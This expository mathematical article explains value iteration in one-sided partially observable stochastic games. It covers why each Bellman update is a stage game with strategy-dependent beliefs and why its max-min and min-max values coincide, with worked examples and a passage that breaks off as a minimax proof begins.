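# Value iteration in two-player games with hidden information: why each stage is a minimax problem, and when max-min equals min-max

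## What do value iteration, beliefs, max-min and min-max mean?

Value iteration is a method for computing the value of a decision problem or game that runs over many stages. It starts with a guess at the value of every situation, improves the guess by looking one stage ahead, and repeats. Lloyd Shapley applied the idea to games between two opponents in 1953, and Richard Bellman's work in the same decade made it a standard tool for problems with a single decision maker.

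Value iteration is harder to apply when one of two opponents cannot see the state of the game, as when the defender of a computer network does not know which machines an intruder controls. That player has to act on a belief, a probability distribution over the possible states, and each round of value iteration involves solving a small game at every belief. A game has two candidate values, depending on which player commits to a strategy first. If the two differ, the value that the method is supposed to improve is not clearly defined.

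### Zero-sum games and their two values

A zero-sum game is a two-player game in which one player's gain is the other's loss. Horák's doctoral thesis, *Scalable Algorithms for Solving Stochastic Games with Limited Partial Observability*, defines one by a set of strategies $X$ for player 1, a set $Y$ for player 2, and a single payoff $u(x,y)$. Player 1 tries to maximize the payoff and player 2 tries to minimize it.

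Suppose player 1 commits to a strategy $x$ and player 2, knowing $x$, picks the most damaging reply. Player 1 then gets $\min_y u(x,y)$, and the best choice of $x$ secures the max-min value, or lower value:

$$\max_{x}\min_{y} u(x,y).$$

If player 2 has to commit first and player 1 replies, the best that player 2 can do is hold the payoff down to the min-max value, or upper value:

$$\min_{y}\max_{x} u(x,y).$$

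The max-min value is never above the min-max value. For any two strategies $x'$ and $y'$,

$$\min_{y} u(x',y)\;\le\; u(x',y')\;\le\;\max_{x} u(x,y').$$

The left end does not depend on $y'$ and the right end does not depend on $x'$, so the inequality still holds when we choose $x'$ to make the left end as large as possible and $y'$ to make the right end as small as possible. This proves that max-min is at most min-max, with no assumption about the game. If a best strategy does not exist, suprema and infima replace the maxima and minima. Either player does at least as well by replying to the other's strategy as by committing first. When max-min and min-max are equal, their common value is the value of the game.

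Matching pennies shows how max-min and min-max can differ. Each player secretly turns a coin to heads or tails, then both reveal their coins at the same time. Player 1 wins 1 if the coins match and loses 1 if they do not.

| | Player 2: heads | Player 2: tails |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1: heads** | +1 | −1 |
| **Player 1: tails** | −1 | +1 |

If the players use only pure strategies, meaning they don't randomise, the max-min value is −1, because player 1 commits to a side first and player 2 can reply with the other. The min-max value is +1, because player 2 commits first and player 1 can copy that choice.

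Now suppose the players randomise. Player 1 shows heads with probability $p$ and player 2 with probability $q$, so the expected payoff is $(2p-1)(2q-1)$. If player 2 knows $p$, they can reduce this to $-|2p-1|$. Player 1 maximises that by choosing $p=1/2$, so the max-min value is 0. Similarly, if player 1 knows $q$, they can raise the payoff to $|2q-1|$. Player 2 minimises that by choosing $q=1/2$, so the min-max value is also 0. Randomising protects the player who commits first because the other player responds to the probabilities, not to the side of the coin actually shown. Von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 guarantees that the two values are equal in every game of this kind with finitely many actions on each side.

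Games of this kind are called matrix games. Player 1 looks for a mixture of actions that guarantees the largest possible average payoff, $v$, against each single action of player 2. Mixed replies need no separate check, because their payoffs are averages of the payoffs from single actions. Finding the best mixture is therefore a linear program, a type of optimisation problem for which fast algorithms exist.

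### Value iteration when everyone sees the state

Take a single decision maker who sees the current state $s$ and chooses an action $a$. The choice earns a reward $R(s,a)$ and moves the process to a new state $s'$ with probability $T(s'\mid s,a)$. This is a Markov decision process. A discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes a reward one stage later count $\gamma$ times as much, so that an endless stream of rewards has a finite sum. If $V(s')$ is an estimate of what each state is worth, looking one stage ahead gives a new estimate:

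$$(HV)(s)=\max_{a}\Big[R(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}T(s'\mid s,a)\,V(s')\Big].$$

$H$ is the Bellman operator, and value iteration applies it repeatedly. It works because discounting shrinks errors. If two estimates differ by at most $d$ at every state, the expressions in the brackets differ by at most $\gamma d$, and so do their maxima. Each application of $H$ therefore brings any estimate closer to the true value, which is the only function that $H$ leaves unchanged.

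With one state, a reward of 1 at every stage and $\gamma=0.9$, the estimates run 0, 1, 1.9, 2.71 and so on towards 10. *Value-Function Approximations for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Hauskrecht, 2011) bounds the error that remains when the iteration is stopped. If the last two estimates differ by at most $\epsilon$ everywhere, the latest is within $\gamma\epsilon/(1-\gamma)$ of the true value. The bound is exact in the one-state example, where the first step changes the estimate by 1 and leaves it 9 short of the true value. When $\gamma$ is close to 1, the remaining error can be much larger than the last change in the estimate.

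Shapley (1953), in *Stochastic Games*, put a second player into this picture. Attia and Oliu-Barton (2018), in *A formula for the value of a stochastic game*, describe the result as the first general dynamic model of a game. Both players see the state and choose actions $a_1$ and $a_2$ simultaneously, and the two actions together determine the reward and the chances of moving to each next state. A maximum over one player's actions no longer makes sense as an update. In its place stands the value of a matrix game, one for each state, with the entries

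$$R(s,a_1,a_2)+\gamma\sum_{s'}T(s'\mid s,a_1,a_2)\,V(s').$$

In Shapley's original version, every stage had some chance of ending play, as the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Stochastic game* entry notes. This kept expected payoffs finite without a discount factor. A discount factor of $\gamma$ has the same effect on expected totals as a chance of $1-\gamma$ that play stops after each stage.

Renault's *A tutorial on Zero-sum Stochastic Games* (2019) gives a short argument for why solving matrix games is the right update. Suppose the values for $n$ remaining stages are already correct. With $n+1$ stages to go, player 1 can play an optimal mixture in the matrix game for the current state and then play optimally in the remaining stages. This guarantees at least the matrix game's value. Player 2 can similarly concede no more than that value, so it must be the value of the longer game. For the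 game without end, Sorin's *Discounted Stochastic Games* shows that the update is again a contraction, meaning that it shrinks errors by a fixed factor, and that its unique fixed point is the game's value. Both players also have optimal strategies that depend only on the current state.

One of Renault's examples, restated here with a one-off prize, is small enough to solve by hand. Each player chooses to wait or to go. If exactly one of them goes, player 1 wins a prize of 1 and play ends. If both go, play ends with no prize, and if both wait, the same stage comes round again. Let $\gamma=3/4$ and let $V$ be the current estimate. When both wait, the continuation is worth $\tfrac34V$. If player 1 waits with probability $p$, they expect $\tfrac34Vp+(1-p)$ against an opponent who waits and $p$ against one who goes. The best $p$ makes these equal, and the update is

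$$V\;\leftarrow\;\frac{1}{2-\tfrac34 V}.$$

The estimates start at 0, rise to 0.5, 0.615, 0.65 and 0.661, and approach 2/3. At the limit, player 1 waits with probability 2/3 at every stage. A single decision maker never needs to randomise like this. Renault treats that case as a matrix game with only one column, where some row is always best.

### When a single decision maker cannot see the state

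A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) has one decision maker and a hidden state. After each action $a$ in state $s$, the process moves to $s'$ and produces an observation $o$ with probability $T(o,s'\mid s,a)$. The decision maker sees $o$ and must base the next action on all past actions and observations, a record that grows at every stage.

The belief replaces that record. Write $b(s)$ for the probability that the state is $s$. After action $a$ and observation $o$, Bayes' rule gives the new belief:

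$$b'(s')=\frac{\sum_{s} b(s)\,T(o,s'\mid s,a)}{P(o\mid b,a)},$$

where the denominator is the overall probability of seeing $o$. Every term on the right is something the decision maker knows. Two different histories that lead to the same belief also lead to the same prospects, so nothing is lost by forgetting the history and keeping only the belief.

One of Hauskrecht's examples is a physician who cannot observe a patient's disease directly. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the patient is ill with probability 0.5, and that a test is positive for 80% of ill patients and 20% of healthy ones. A positive result raises the belief that the patient is ill to 0.8. If the tests' errors are independent, a second positive raises it to about 0.94, while a negative returns it to 0.5.

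With beliefs in the role of states, the Bellman operator looks much as before:

$$(HV)(b)=\max_{a}\Big[\sum_s b(s)R(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{o}P(o\mid b,a)\,V(b')\Big],$$

where $b'$ is the belief that follows from $b$, $a$ and $o$. The trouble is that there are infinitely many beliefs, so no computer can update them one by one. What rescues the method is the shape of the value function.

Fix a complete plan: an action now, and for each possible observation a plan for the stages after it. Starting from each state, the plan has some expected payoff. Starting from a belief, its expected payoff is the average of those numbers, weighted by the belief. The payoff of a fixed plan is thus a linear function of the belief, given by one number per state, and the name for such a function is an alpha-vector. If the plan begins with action $a$ and continues after observation $o$ with a plan whose alpha-vector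 is $\alpha^o$, its own alpha-vector is

$$\alpha(s)=R(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{o,s'}T(o,s'\mid s,a)\,\alpha^{o}(s').$$

The decision maker picks whichever plan is best at the current belief, so the value function is the maximum of all these linear functions. A maximum of linear functions is convex, which means that a straight line between two points on its graph never passes below the graph.

With two states, the value can be drawn as a graph. *ChronosPerseus* (2022), a paper on an algorithm for a relative of the POMDP, puts the belief on the horizontal axis and the value on the vertical. An alpha-vector is then a straight line joining its values in the two states. Suppose treating a patient is worth 8 if they are ill and 2 if they are healthy, while waiting is worth 0 if they are ill and 10 if they are healthy. As the probability of illness goes from 0 to 1, the line for treatment rises from 2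 to 8 and the line for waiting falls from 10 to 0. They cross at a probability of 0.5, where both have value 5. The upper edge of the two lines is a V that starts at 10, drops to 5 and rises to 8.

The dip in the V shows how much the physician would gain from knowing more. At a belief of 0.5, the best choice is worth 5. If the physician first learned the patient's true condition, the expected payoff would be 9, the average of 10 and 8. With the 80% test, treatment is worth 6.8 after a positive result and waiting is worth 8 after a negative one, for an average of 7.4. Because the V is convex, free information never lowers a single decision maker's expected payoff.

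With a finite number of stages there are finitely many plans, so the value function consists of finitely many flat pieces, as Smallwood and Sondik proved in 1973. With infinitely many stages it stays convex but may no longer be made of flat pieces, as *Policy Iteration for Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (2014) points out, though functions with flat pieces can approximate it as closely as one likes. The number of alpha-vectors can grow very quickly. With $|A|$ actions and $|O|$ observations, one update turns $n$ vectors into as many as $|A|\,n^{|O|}$. With two actions and two observations, a single starting vector can grow to 2, then 8, then 128, then 32,768. Algorithms discard vectors that are never the best at any belief, but finding those vectors also takes a lot of computation.

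### One-sided partially observable stochastic games

Put a second player and a hidden state together and the result is a partially observable stochastic game (POSG). In the general form each player receives private observations. Player 1 then has to form beliefs about the state, about what player 2 believes, about what player 2 thinks player 1 believes, and so on without end. Horák avoids the regress by studying games in which one player sees everything. A one-sided POSG is a zero-sum game with the following parts:

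- a finite set of states $S$, and a starting belief over them that both players know;
- finite sets of actions, $A_1$ for player 1 and $A_2$ for player 2;
- a finite set of observations $O$;
- transition probabilities $T(o,s'\mid s,a_1,a_2)$, the chance that actions $a_1$ and $a_2$ in state $s$ produce observation $o$ and new state $s'$;
- a reward $R(s,a_1,a_2)$ to player 1, which is a loss of the same size to player 2;
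- a discount factor $\gamma$ strictly between 0 and 1.

Each stage begins with player 2 seeing the current state. Both players then choose their actions at the same time. The game produces a reward, moves to the next state and generates an observation. Player 1 sees only the observation and remembers their own action. The state, player 2's action and the reward stay hidden from player 1, the reward because it could reveal the state. Player 2 sees all of it, including player 1's action and observation. According to *Compact Representation of Value Function in Partially Observable Stochastic Games* (2019), the only thing player 2 does not know is the action player 1 is about to take. Player 1 maximises the expected discounted sum of rewards and player 2 minimises it. That sum lies between the smallest and the largest single reward, each divided by $1-\gamma$.

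Horák justifies giving player 2 perfect information with an argument from security. A defender rarely knows how much an attacker has found out, so it is safe to assume the worst. This holds in zero-sum games because a fully informed opponent can do anything a less informed one could, by ignoring some of the information. Whatever player 1 can guarantee against the fully informed player 2, they can therefore also guarantee against a less informed one, and they might do better. The model also includes POMDPs as the special case where player 2 has only one action.

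### Two ways to randomise over many stages

There is only one way to randomise in a single round of matching pennies, but there are two in a game with many stages. A player using a behavioural strategy randomises afresh at each decision. In a one-sided POSG, player 1's behavioural strategy assigns a distribution over actions to every sequence of their own past actions and observations, and player 2's assigns one to every full history of the game up to the current state. A player using a mixed strategy randomises once, before play starts, by drawing a deterministic plan that covers every situation that might arise, and then follows that plan.

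Mixed and behavioural strategies are equivalent only if players remember enough. Suppose a player chooses heads or tails twice, and a mixed strategy picks "heads both times" or "tails both times" with equal probability. A behavioural strategy can reproduce this by choosing heads or tails with equal probability at the first decision and repeating that choice at the second. But if the player has forgotten the first choice by then, a behavioural strategy makes the two choices independently, and independent choices cannot produce two heads half the time and two tails the other half.

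Perfect recall, under which a player never forgets their own past actions and observations, rules this out. If two courses of play once looked different to a player, or if the player acted differently in them, they never look the same to that player later. Harold Kuhn proved in 1953 that, with perfect recall, every mixed strategy has a behavioural strategy that gives every course of play the same probability, whatever the opponent does, and the reverse also holds (Kuhn's theorem). To convert a mixed strategy into a behavioural one, the player considers at each decision only the plans that fit what they have done and seen so far, and plays each action with the share of those plans' total probability that belongs to plans choosing it. In Foo and Schipper's statement of the theorem, perfect recall is also necessary for every mixed strategy to have a behavioural equivalent.

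Kuhn worked with finite games. Renault cites Robert Aumann's 1964 extension to play that never ends, which is the case that matters here. Both players in a one-sided POSG have perfect recall, so an analysis can use either mixed or behavioural strategies, whichever is more convenient. Behavioural strategies suit value iteration because they split into one choice per stage.

### What player 1 is missing

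In a POMDP, value iteration can run on the decision maker's beliefs because the decision maker knows how likely each observation is in each state, which the Bayes update requires. In a one-sided POSG, that likelihood also depends on what player 2 secretly chooses to do in each state, so player 1 can't update beliefs the same way.

Suppose the state is equally likely to be A or B and never changes, and player 1 observes whether player 2 goes left or right. When player 1 observes left, the correct belief depends on player 2's strategy. If player 2 goes left in both states, the observation carries no information and the belief in A stays at 0.5. If player 2 goes left only in A, the belief in A becomes 1. If player 2 goes left with probability 3/4 in A and 1/4 in B, the belief in A becomes 0.75.

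Player 2 must also decide how much to exploit its knowledge of the state. Doing so may benefit player 2 now but reveal the state to player 1 for every later stage. How much this hurts player 2 depends on the value of the resulting belief, which is what value iteration is trying to compute. The Bellman update at a belief must therefore determine both players' choices together, in a one-stage game whose payoff includes the value of the next belief. In Shapley's games, the estimate $V$ fixes each entry of the matrix. Here the value of the next belief depends on the probabilities with which player 2 chooses its actions, so the stage is not an ordinary matrix game, and the equality of its max-min and min-max values needs its own proof.

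## How does one Bellman update become a one-stage game?

A Bellman update at a belief $b$ takes an estimate $V$ of the game's value from the next stage on and computes the game's value now. In a one-sided POSG, it does this by solving a one-stage game, whose payoff follows from what each player knows when the stage ends.

### What both players know after one stage

At a single stage, player 1 picks a stage strategy $\pi_1$, a distribution over their actions. Player 1 can't see the state, so the same distribution applies in every state. Player 2 does see it, so their stage strategy $\pi_2$ contains a separate distribution for each state, with $\pi_2(a_2\mid s)$ the probability of action $a_2$ in state $s$. Together with the belief, these choices fix the probability of every possible course of the stage:

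$$\Pr[s,a_1,a_2,o,s']=\pi_1(a_1)\cdot b(s)\,\pi_2(a_2\mid s)\cdot T(o,s'\mid s,a_1,a_2).$$

After the stage, both players know player 1's action $a_1$ and the observation $o$, and neither player forgets anything. Each pair $(a_1,o)$ therefore starts a subgame that the players can analyse separately. A stage with two actions for player 1 and three observations leads to at most six subgames. If player 2 did not see the observation, the players could not analyse the subgames separately, because player 2 would later have to choose one action for several of them.

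Each subgame is also a copy of the original game with a new starting belief. At its start, player 1 may be unsure about the old state, player 2's action and the new state. But all later rewards and transitions depend only on the new state and the players' later actions. Two histories that end in the same new state have identical futures, so we can add their probabilities. Horák and Bošanský (2016), in *Dynamic Programming for One-Sided Partially Observable Pursuit-Evasion Games*, proved this step for a pursuer hunting an unseen evader on a graph. If the evader could have reached a vertex from several others, merging those histories doesn't change the value of the subgame. The update therefore needs only one distribution over new states for each subgame.

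### A belief that depends on a strategy

Bayes' rule gives that distribution. After action $a_1$ and observation $o$, the belief that the new state is $s'$ is

$$\tau(b,a_1,\pi_2,o)(s')=\frac{\sum_{s,a_2} b(s)\,\pi_2(a_2\mid s)\,T(o,s'\mid s,a_1,a_2)}{\Pr[o\mid b,a_1,\pi_2]},$$

where the denominator is the sum of the numerator over all new states. Player 1's own probability $\pi_1(a_1)$ appeared above and below the line and has cancelled. Player 1 knows which action they took, so it makes no difference how likely they were to take it.

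Player 2's probabilities do not cancel. The sum runs over every state and action, so the new belief depends on player 2's whole stage strategy, including what player 2 would have done in states that did not occur. The action player 2 actually took does not enter separately. This is why, in the previous section's left-or-right example, the same move by player 2 in the same state could leave player 1 with different beliefs.

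Player 2 can compute $\tau$ exactly because they know their own strategy, but player 1 can compute it only by assuming a strategy for player 2. *Optimal strategies in repeated games with incomplete information* (2014) draws the same contrast for repeated games. When both players have private information, neither can use the recursive formula for the values to build a strategy, because the updated probabilities depend on the opponent's strategy. When only one player has private information, that player controls these probabilities and can compute them.

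A hidden state alone does not cause this difficulty. In a hidden stochastic game, neither player sees the state, but both see the actions and a public signal. The belief update in *Approximating the Uniform Value in Hidden Stochastic Games with Doeblin Condition* (2026) uses the two actions actually played and needs no strategy. Player 2's action reveals nothing about the state, because player 2 knows no more about it than player 1 does. The game then becomes an ordinary stochastic game whose visible states are beliefs, and Shapley's matrices apply at each stage. They no longer apply when player 2 knows or does something that player 1 cannot see. When both players have private information, as in *Nash Approximation Gap in Truncated Infinite-horizon Partially Observable Markov Games* (2026), the shared belief evolves with both players' prescriptions, which are whole rules from private information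 to actions.

### The payoff of the stage game

Suppose both players have fixed their stage strategies. Player 1's expected total is then

$$u(\pi_1,\pi_2)=\mathbb{E}_{b,\pi_1,\pi_2}[R]+\gamma\sum_{a_1,o}\Pr[a_1,o]\;V\big(\tau(b,a_1,\pi_2,o)\big).$$

Horák, Bošanský and Pěchouček, in *Heuristic Search Value Iteration for One-Sided Partially Observable Stochastic Games*, separate this payoff into an immediate and a subsequent part. The immediate part is the expected reward at this stage:

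$$\mathbb{E}_{b,\pi_1,\pi_2}[R]=\sum_{a_1}\pi_1(a_1)\sum_{s}b(s)\sum_{a_2}\pi_2(a_2\mid s)\,R(s,a_1,a_2).$$

The immediate part of the payoff is an average of the rewards for single actions, as in a matrix game with randomised play. The subsequent part is a sum over the subgames, each contributing its probability, $\Pr[a_1,o]$, times the estimated value of starting from the belief in that subgame. The factor $\gamma$ discounts this sum because the subgames start one stage later.

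For a given $b$ and $V$, this payoff defines the stage game, a zero-sum game in which each player's move is a stage strategy. Player 1 chooses $\pi_1$ to make $u$ large and player 2 chooses $\pi_2$ to make it small. The updated value $(HV)(b)$ is the value of this game:

$$(HV)(b)=\max_{\pi_1}\min_{\pi_2}u(\pi_1,\pi_2)=\min_{\pi_2}\max_{\pi_1}u(\pi_1,\pi_2).$$

The second equality needs a proof, which the next section gives.

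The payoff is easiest to justify when player 2 commits first. Player 1 then knows $\pi_2$, can compute the new belief, and can expect $V$ at that belief from the rest of the game. When player 1 commits first, the same formula seems to overstate player 1's payoff, because it values the later stages as if player 1 will know $\pi_2$ when they begin, but player 1 is not told $\pi_2$. This does not affect the value of the game, but proving this requires both von Neumann's and Sion's minimax theorems.

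The two parts of the payoff can conflict, as a small example shows. The state is A or B with equal probability and never changes. At the first stage, player 1 only watches while player 2 goes left or right. Player 1 loses 1 if player 2 goes left in A or right in B, and nothing otherwise. At the second and last stage, player 1 guesses the state, winning $K$ if the guess is correct and losing $K$ if it is wrong. If player 1 believes the state is A with probability $p$, the better guess has an expected payoff of $V=K|2p-1|$.

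Suppose player 2 goes left with probability $x$ in A and $y$ in B. The expected reward at the first stage is $-(1+x-y)/2$. Player 1 observes left with probability $(x+y)/2$ and then believes in A with probability $x/(x+y)$. Multiplying that observation's probability by the value of the belief gives $K|x-y|/2$. Observing right contributes the same amount, so the full payoff is

$$u=-\tfrac12-\tfrac12(x-y)+\gamma K\,|x-y|.$$

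The difference $x-y$ measures how much player 2 acts on what they know. Each unit gains player 2 half a point now and loses them $\gamma K$ later. With $\gamma=0.9$ and $K=0.4$, the later loss is only 0.36, so player 2 goes left in A and right in B, which reveals the state and holds player 1 to −0.64. With $K=1$, the later loss is 0.9. Player 2 then does best to behave the same way in both states, which holds player 1 to −0.5, whereas going left in A and right in B would give player 1 −0.1.

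Game theorists have studied this choice since Aumann and Maschler's work on repeated games in which the state never changes. *Solving Two-State Markov Games with Incomplete Information on One Side* (2019) describes an informed player who either reveals nothing at a stage or "splits" the opponent's belief between two other values. When player 2 exploits the state fully in the example, the belief of 0.5 splits into 0 and 1, each with probability one half. Player 2 can spread the beliefs out, but their average must stay at 0.5 when the state does not change. The informed player in that paper maximises, so the value function there is concave, whereas in this model it is convex.

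### Matching pennies, one player at a time

Matching pennies can be played in sequence if whoever moves second does not see the first coin. As a one-sided POSG, it starts in a state $s_0$ that both players know. Player 2 picks heads or tails, and the game moves to a state $s_H$ or $s_T$ that records the choice. Player 1 does not see the choice. At the second stage, player 1 guesses heads or tails, receiving $1/\gamma$ for a right guess and $-1/\gamma$ for a wrong one. After that, the game stays in a final state where every reward is zero. Dividing the rewards by $\gamma$ cancels the one-stage discount, so a guess is worth plus or minus 1 from the start of the game.

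Work backwards from the guess. If player 1 believes that the coin shows heads with probability $q$, guessing heads is worth $(2q-1)/\gamma$ on average and guessing tails is worth $(1-2q)/\gamma$. The better guess is worth

$$V(q)=\frac{|2q-1|}{\gamma}.$$

Now take the stage game at $s_0$. Player 2's stage strategy is the probability $q$ of picking heads. There is no reward yet, and nothing player 1 does at this stage matters. The one observation that player 1 receives is the same whichever side player 2 picks, so there is one subgame to consider, and player 1's belief there is $q$ itself. The payoff is

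$$u=0+\gamma\cdot\frac{|2q-1|}{\gamma}=|2q-1|.$$

Player 2 minimizes this by choosing $q=1/2$, so the stage value is 0. Ordinary matching pennies has the same value, because a player who can't see the opponent's coin gains nothing from moving second.

Shapley's method would build a matrix at $s_0$ by assigning a continuation value to each pure action. If player 2 picks heads, the next state is $s_H$, and player 1, knowing the state, would guess heads and get 1. If player 2 picks tails, player 1 would guess tails and also get 1. Both entries are 1, so the matrix game has value 1 however player 2 randomises.

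| Probability of heads, $q$ | Payoff in the stage game | Payoff from the matrix |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3/4 | 1/2 | 1 |
| 1/2 | 0 | 1 |

The matrix represents a different game, in which player 1 sees the coin before guessing. Its payoffs are found by evaluating $V$ at the next belief for each of player 2's actions and then averaging, whereas the stage game averages over those actions first to find the belief and then evaluates $V$ there. Because $V$ is convex, the matrix payoff is always at least as large as the stage game's. The difference is what player 1 would gain from information about player 2's choice.

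The stage game also has the same value as simultaneous play when the prizes are unequal. Suppose player 1 wins 3 when both coins show heads, wins 1 when both show tails and loses 1 otherwise, with every amount again divided by $\gamma$. Guessing heads is now worth $4q-1$ from the start of the game, and guessing tails is worth $1-2q$. Player 2 minimises the larger of these by setting them equal, at $q=1/3$, which gives a stage value of $1/3$. In simultaneous play, player 1 can guarantee the same $1/3$ by playing heads one third of the time. The Shapley-style matrix has entries of 3 and 1, so player 2 would pick the 1 and the value would be 1 instead of $1/3$.

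### Computing the stage value

In both versions, player 2 minimised the larger of two straight lines. A larger stage game can be solved in much the same way when $V$ is the maximum of finitely many alpha-vectors $\alpha_1,\dots,\alpha_k$. Horák and colleagues turn the stage game into a linear program, and *Compact Representation of Value Function in Partially Observable Stochastic Games* writes it with the variables $w(s,a_2)=b(s)\,\pi_2(a_2\mid s)$, the joint probability that the state is $s$ and player 2 takes action $a_2$. For each state $s$, these probabilities must add up to $b(s)$.

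At first sight the new belief is a problem for a linear program, because Bayes' rule divides by the probability of the observation. But the payoff multiplies $V$ by that same probability, and the two cancel. What each observation $o$ after action $a_1$ contributes is

$$\max_i\;\sum_{s'}\alpha_i(s')\sum_{s,a_2} w(s,a_2)\,T(o,s'\mid s,a_1,a_2),$$

which is a maximum of linear functions of $w$. Player 2 looks for the smallest number $U$ that is at least as large as the immediate reward plus $\gamma$ times these contributions, for every action $a_1$. In matching pennies, the two alpha-vectors are "guess heads" and "guess tails". The program reduces to finding the smallest $U$ with $U\ge 2q-1$ and $U\ge 1-2q$, which is 0.

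Using joint probabilities also keeps the program small. With 10 states and 3 actions, player 2 has $3^{10}=59{,}049$ deterministic plans for a single stage, but $w$ has only 30 entries.

### Two familiar updates as special cases

The stage game should agree with the two updates of the previous section when the game reduces to the settings they were made for.

If player 2 has only one action, $\pi_2$ leaves nothing to choose. It drops out of the belief formula, which becomes the POMDP's Bayes rule. The payoff becomes

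$$u=\sum_{a_1}\pi_1(a_1)\Big[\sum_s b(s)R(s,a_1)+\gamma\sum_o P(o\mid b,a_1)\,V(b')\Big].$$

This is an average of the bracketed numbers, one for each of player 1's actions. No average can exceed the largest of them, so player 1 can take the best single action, which gives the POMDP update.

For the other case, suppose that the observation always names the new state. Player 1's next belief is then a certainty whatever strategy player 2 uses, and $V$ needs only one number $V(s')$ per state. The payoff becomes

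$$u=\sum_{a_1}\pi_1(a_1)\sum_{s}b(s)\sum_{a_2}\pi_2(a_2\mid s)\Big[R(s,a_1,a_2)+\gamma\sum_{s'}T(s'\mid s,a_1,a_2)\,V(s')\Big].$$

If player 1 knows the current state as well, only one $s$ remains in the sum, and the bracket is the entry of Shapley's matrix. If player 1 is unsure of the state at the first stage, that stage is still a matrix game, but each column is a plan that gives player 2's action in every state. Letting player 1 see player 2's action while the state stays hidden would not be enough, because in the left-or-right example player 1 sees every move and the belief still depends on player 2's strategy.

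### Where the formulation came from

Game theorists used one-stage recursions like this well before anyone built algorithms on them. *The value of Repeated Games with an informed controller* (2008) proves a "standard recursive formula" for games in which the informed player controls how the state changes. At each stage, the informed player chooses a distribution over actions for every state, and the continuation game depends on all of these distributions.

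Horák and Bošanský arrived at their version in 2016 through pursuit and evasion. A team of pursuers moves on a graph, and everyone knows where the pursuers are. The evader sees them, while they have only a belief about the evader's position. Both sides move at the same time, and the pursuers earn a single reward of 1, discounted by the number of rounds they need to catch the evader. If the pursuers stand at $s_p$ and know that they have not yet caught the evader, the value with $t$ rounds left is

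$$v^t_{s_p}(b)=\gamma\,\max_{\pi_p}\min_{\pi_e}\sum_{s_p'}\pi_p(s_p')\;v^{t-1}_{s_p'}(b_{\pi_e}),$$

where $s_p'$ is the pursuers' next position and $b_{\pi_e}$ is the belief after the evader has moved according to the stage strategy $\pi_e$. To derive this, Horák and Bošanský first fix both sides' strategies for one round and assume optimal play afterwards. This pins down the belief in each subgame, and there is one subgame for each move of the pursuers. Only then do they let both sides choose their strategies for the round.

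They also show why simultaneous moves matter. In their example, a single pursuer picks one of three vertices with equal probability and catches the evader with probability 1/3 in the first round. An evader who saw the pursuer's move first would always escape. The formula gives the same 1/3 chance of capture. With one round left, $v^0$ is the probability that the evader is on the pursuer's vertex. If each side can reach any of the three vertices, neither can do better than to choose evenly among them, so the value is $\gamma/3$.

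Pursuers in this model observe only their own moves and whether they have caught the evader. In 2017 Horák, Bošanský and Pěchouček extended the approach to arbitrary observations and to rewards at every stage, which produced the payoff $u$ used here. They also wrote the update as a min-max, whereas the pursuit paper used a max-min. Either order correctly defines the update only because the two values are equal.

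Kaplowitz, Bohnet Zurcher and colleagues (2026), in *Epsilon-Nash Equilibria in History-Dependent SA-MDPs*, use the general model from a 2023 journal article by Horák, Bošanský, Kovařík and Kiekintveld to study a reinforcement-learning agent whose opponent tampers with what the agent sees. The opponent knows the true state and reports a possibly false one from a permitted set, and the agent acts on the report. Because the players move in turn, Kaplowitz and colleagues split each step into two stages, much as in sequential matching pennies. The opponent chooses a report at the first stage, and the agent chooses an action at the second. At each stage, the player who isn't choosing has only a dummy action.

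Each of the two stages has a discount factor of $\sqrt{\gamma}$, so a full step is still discounted by $\gamma$. Rewards arrive at the second stage, so dividing them by $\sqrt{\gamma}$ cancels the extra discount. The only other change to the stage games is that each player is limited to the actions permitted at that point. The agent's permitted actions must be the same in every state consistent with what the agent has seen. Otherwise, the agent could learn something about the hidden state from the list of permitted actions.

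## Why are max-min and min-max equal in the stage game?

Max-min and min-max are equal by von Neumann's minimax theorem, because the stage game's payoff is linear in player 1's stage strategy and convex in player 2's. Most of the theorem's conditions are easy to check for the stage game, but convexity in player 2's strategy is harder to show, and it can fail if the estimate $V$ is not convex.

### Von Neumann's theorem

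Von Neumann (1928), in *Zur Theorie der Gesellschaftsspiele*, proved his minimax theorem for zero-sum games between two players. As Kjeldsen (2001) recounts in *John von Neumann's Conception of the Minimax Theorem*, von Neumann first reduced a game of many moves to a single choice for each player. That choice is a strategy, meaning a complete plan for every situation that might arise. A finite game has finitely many plans, and averaging over chance events gives one expected payoff for each pair of plans. These payoffs form a matrix $A$, with a row for each of player 1's plans and a column for each of player 2's.

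Suppose player 1 chooses rows with probabilities $x$ and player 2 chooses columns with probabilities $y$. The expected payoff is $x^\top A y$, the average of the entries weighted by both sets of probabilities. The theorem, which MathWorld's *Minimax Theorem* gives in this matrix form, is

$$\max_x\min_y\,x^\top A y=\min_y\max_x\,x^\top A y.$$

This version does not cover the stage game, because it requires a payoff $x^\top A y$ that is linear in $y$. The stage game's payoff includes the value of a belief that depends on $\pi_2$, so it may not be linear in $\pi_2$. In sequential matching pennies, for example, the payoff was $|2q-1|$, which is not linear in player 2's probability $q$.

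A more general version allows such payoffs. Let $X$ and $Y$ be compact convex sets, and let $f(x,y)$ be a continuous function that is concave in $x$ for every fixed $y$ and convex in $y$ for every fixed $x$. Then

$$\max_{x\in X}\min_{y\in Y} f(x,y)=\min_{y\in Y}\max_{x\in X} f(x,y).$$

A set is convex if it contains the whole line segment between any two of its points. In finitely many dimensions, a set is compact if it is bounded and includes its boundary. A function is concave if its negative is convex. A linear function is both convex and concave, so matrix games are a special case. Mathematicians usually credit this version to von Neumann too, and some also cite Hukukane Nikaidô's *On von Neumann's minimax theorem* (1954).

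### A short proof for matrices

Von Neumann's original proof is reputed to be very difficult. Kjeldsen found that it neither sets up a system of linear inequalities nor mentions fixed points, although later writers have read both into it. Von Neumann recognised the theorem's connections to these ideas gradually, and his 1944 book with Oskar Morgenstern contains a completely different proof. In 1953 Maurice Fréchet argued that the theorem was not so important, because it follows easily from older results on linear inequalities.

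The proof below is the later, easier one. It uses one fact from geometry, that a flat surface can separate two convex sets that do not overlap. In two dimensions, this surface is a straight line.

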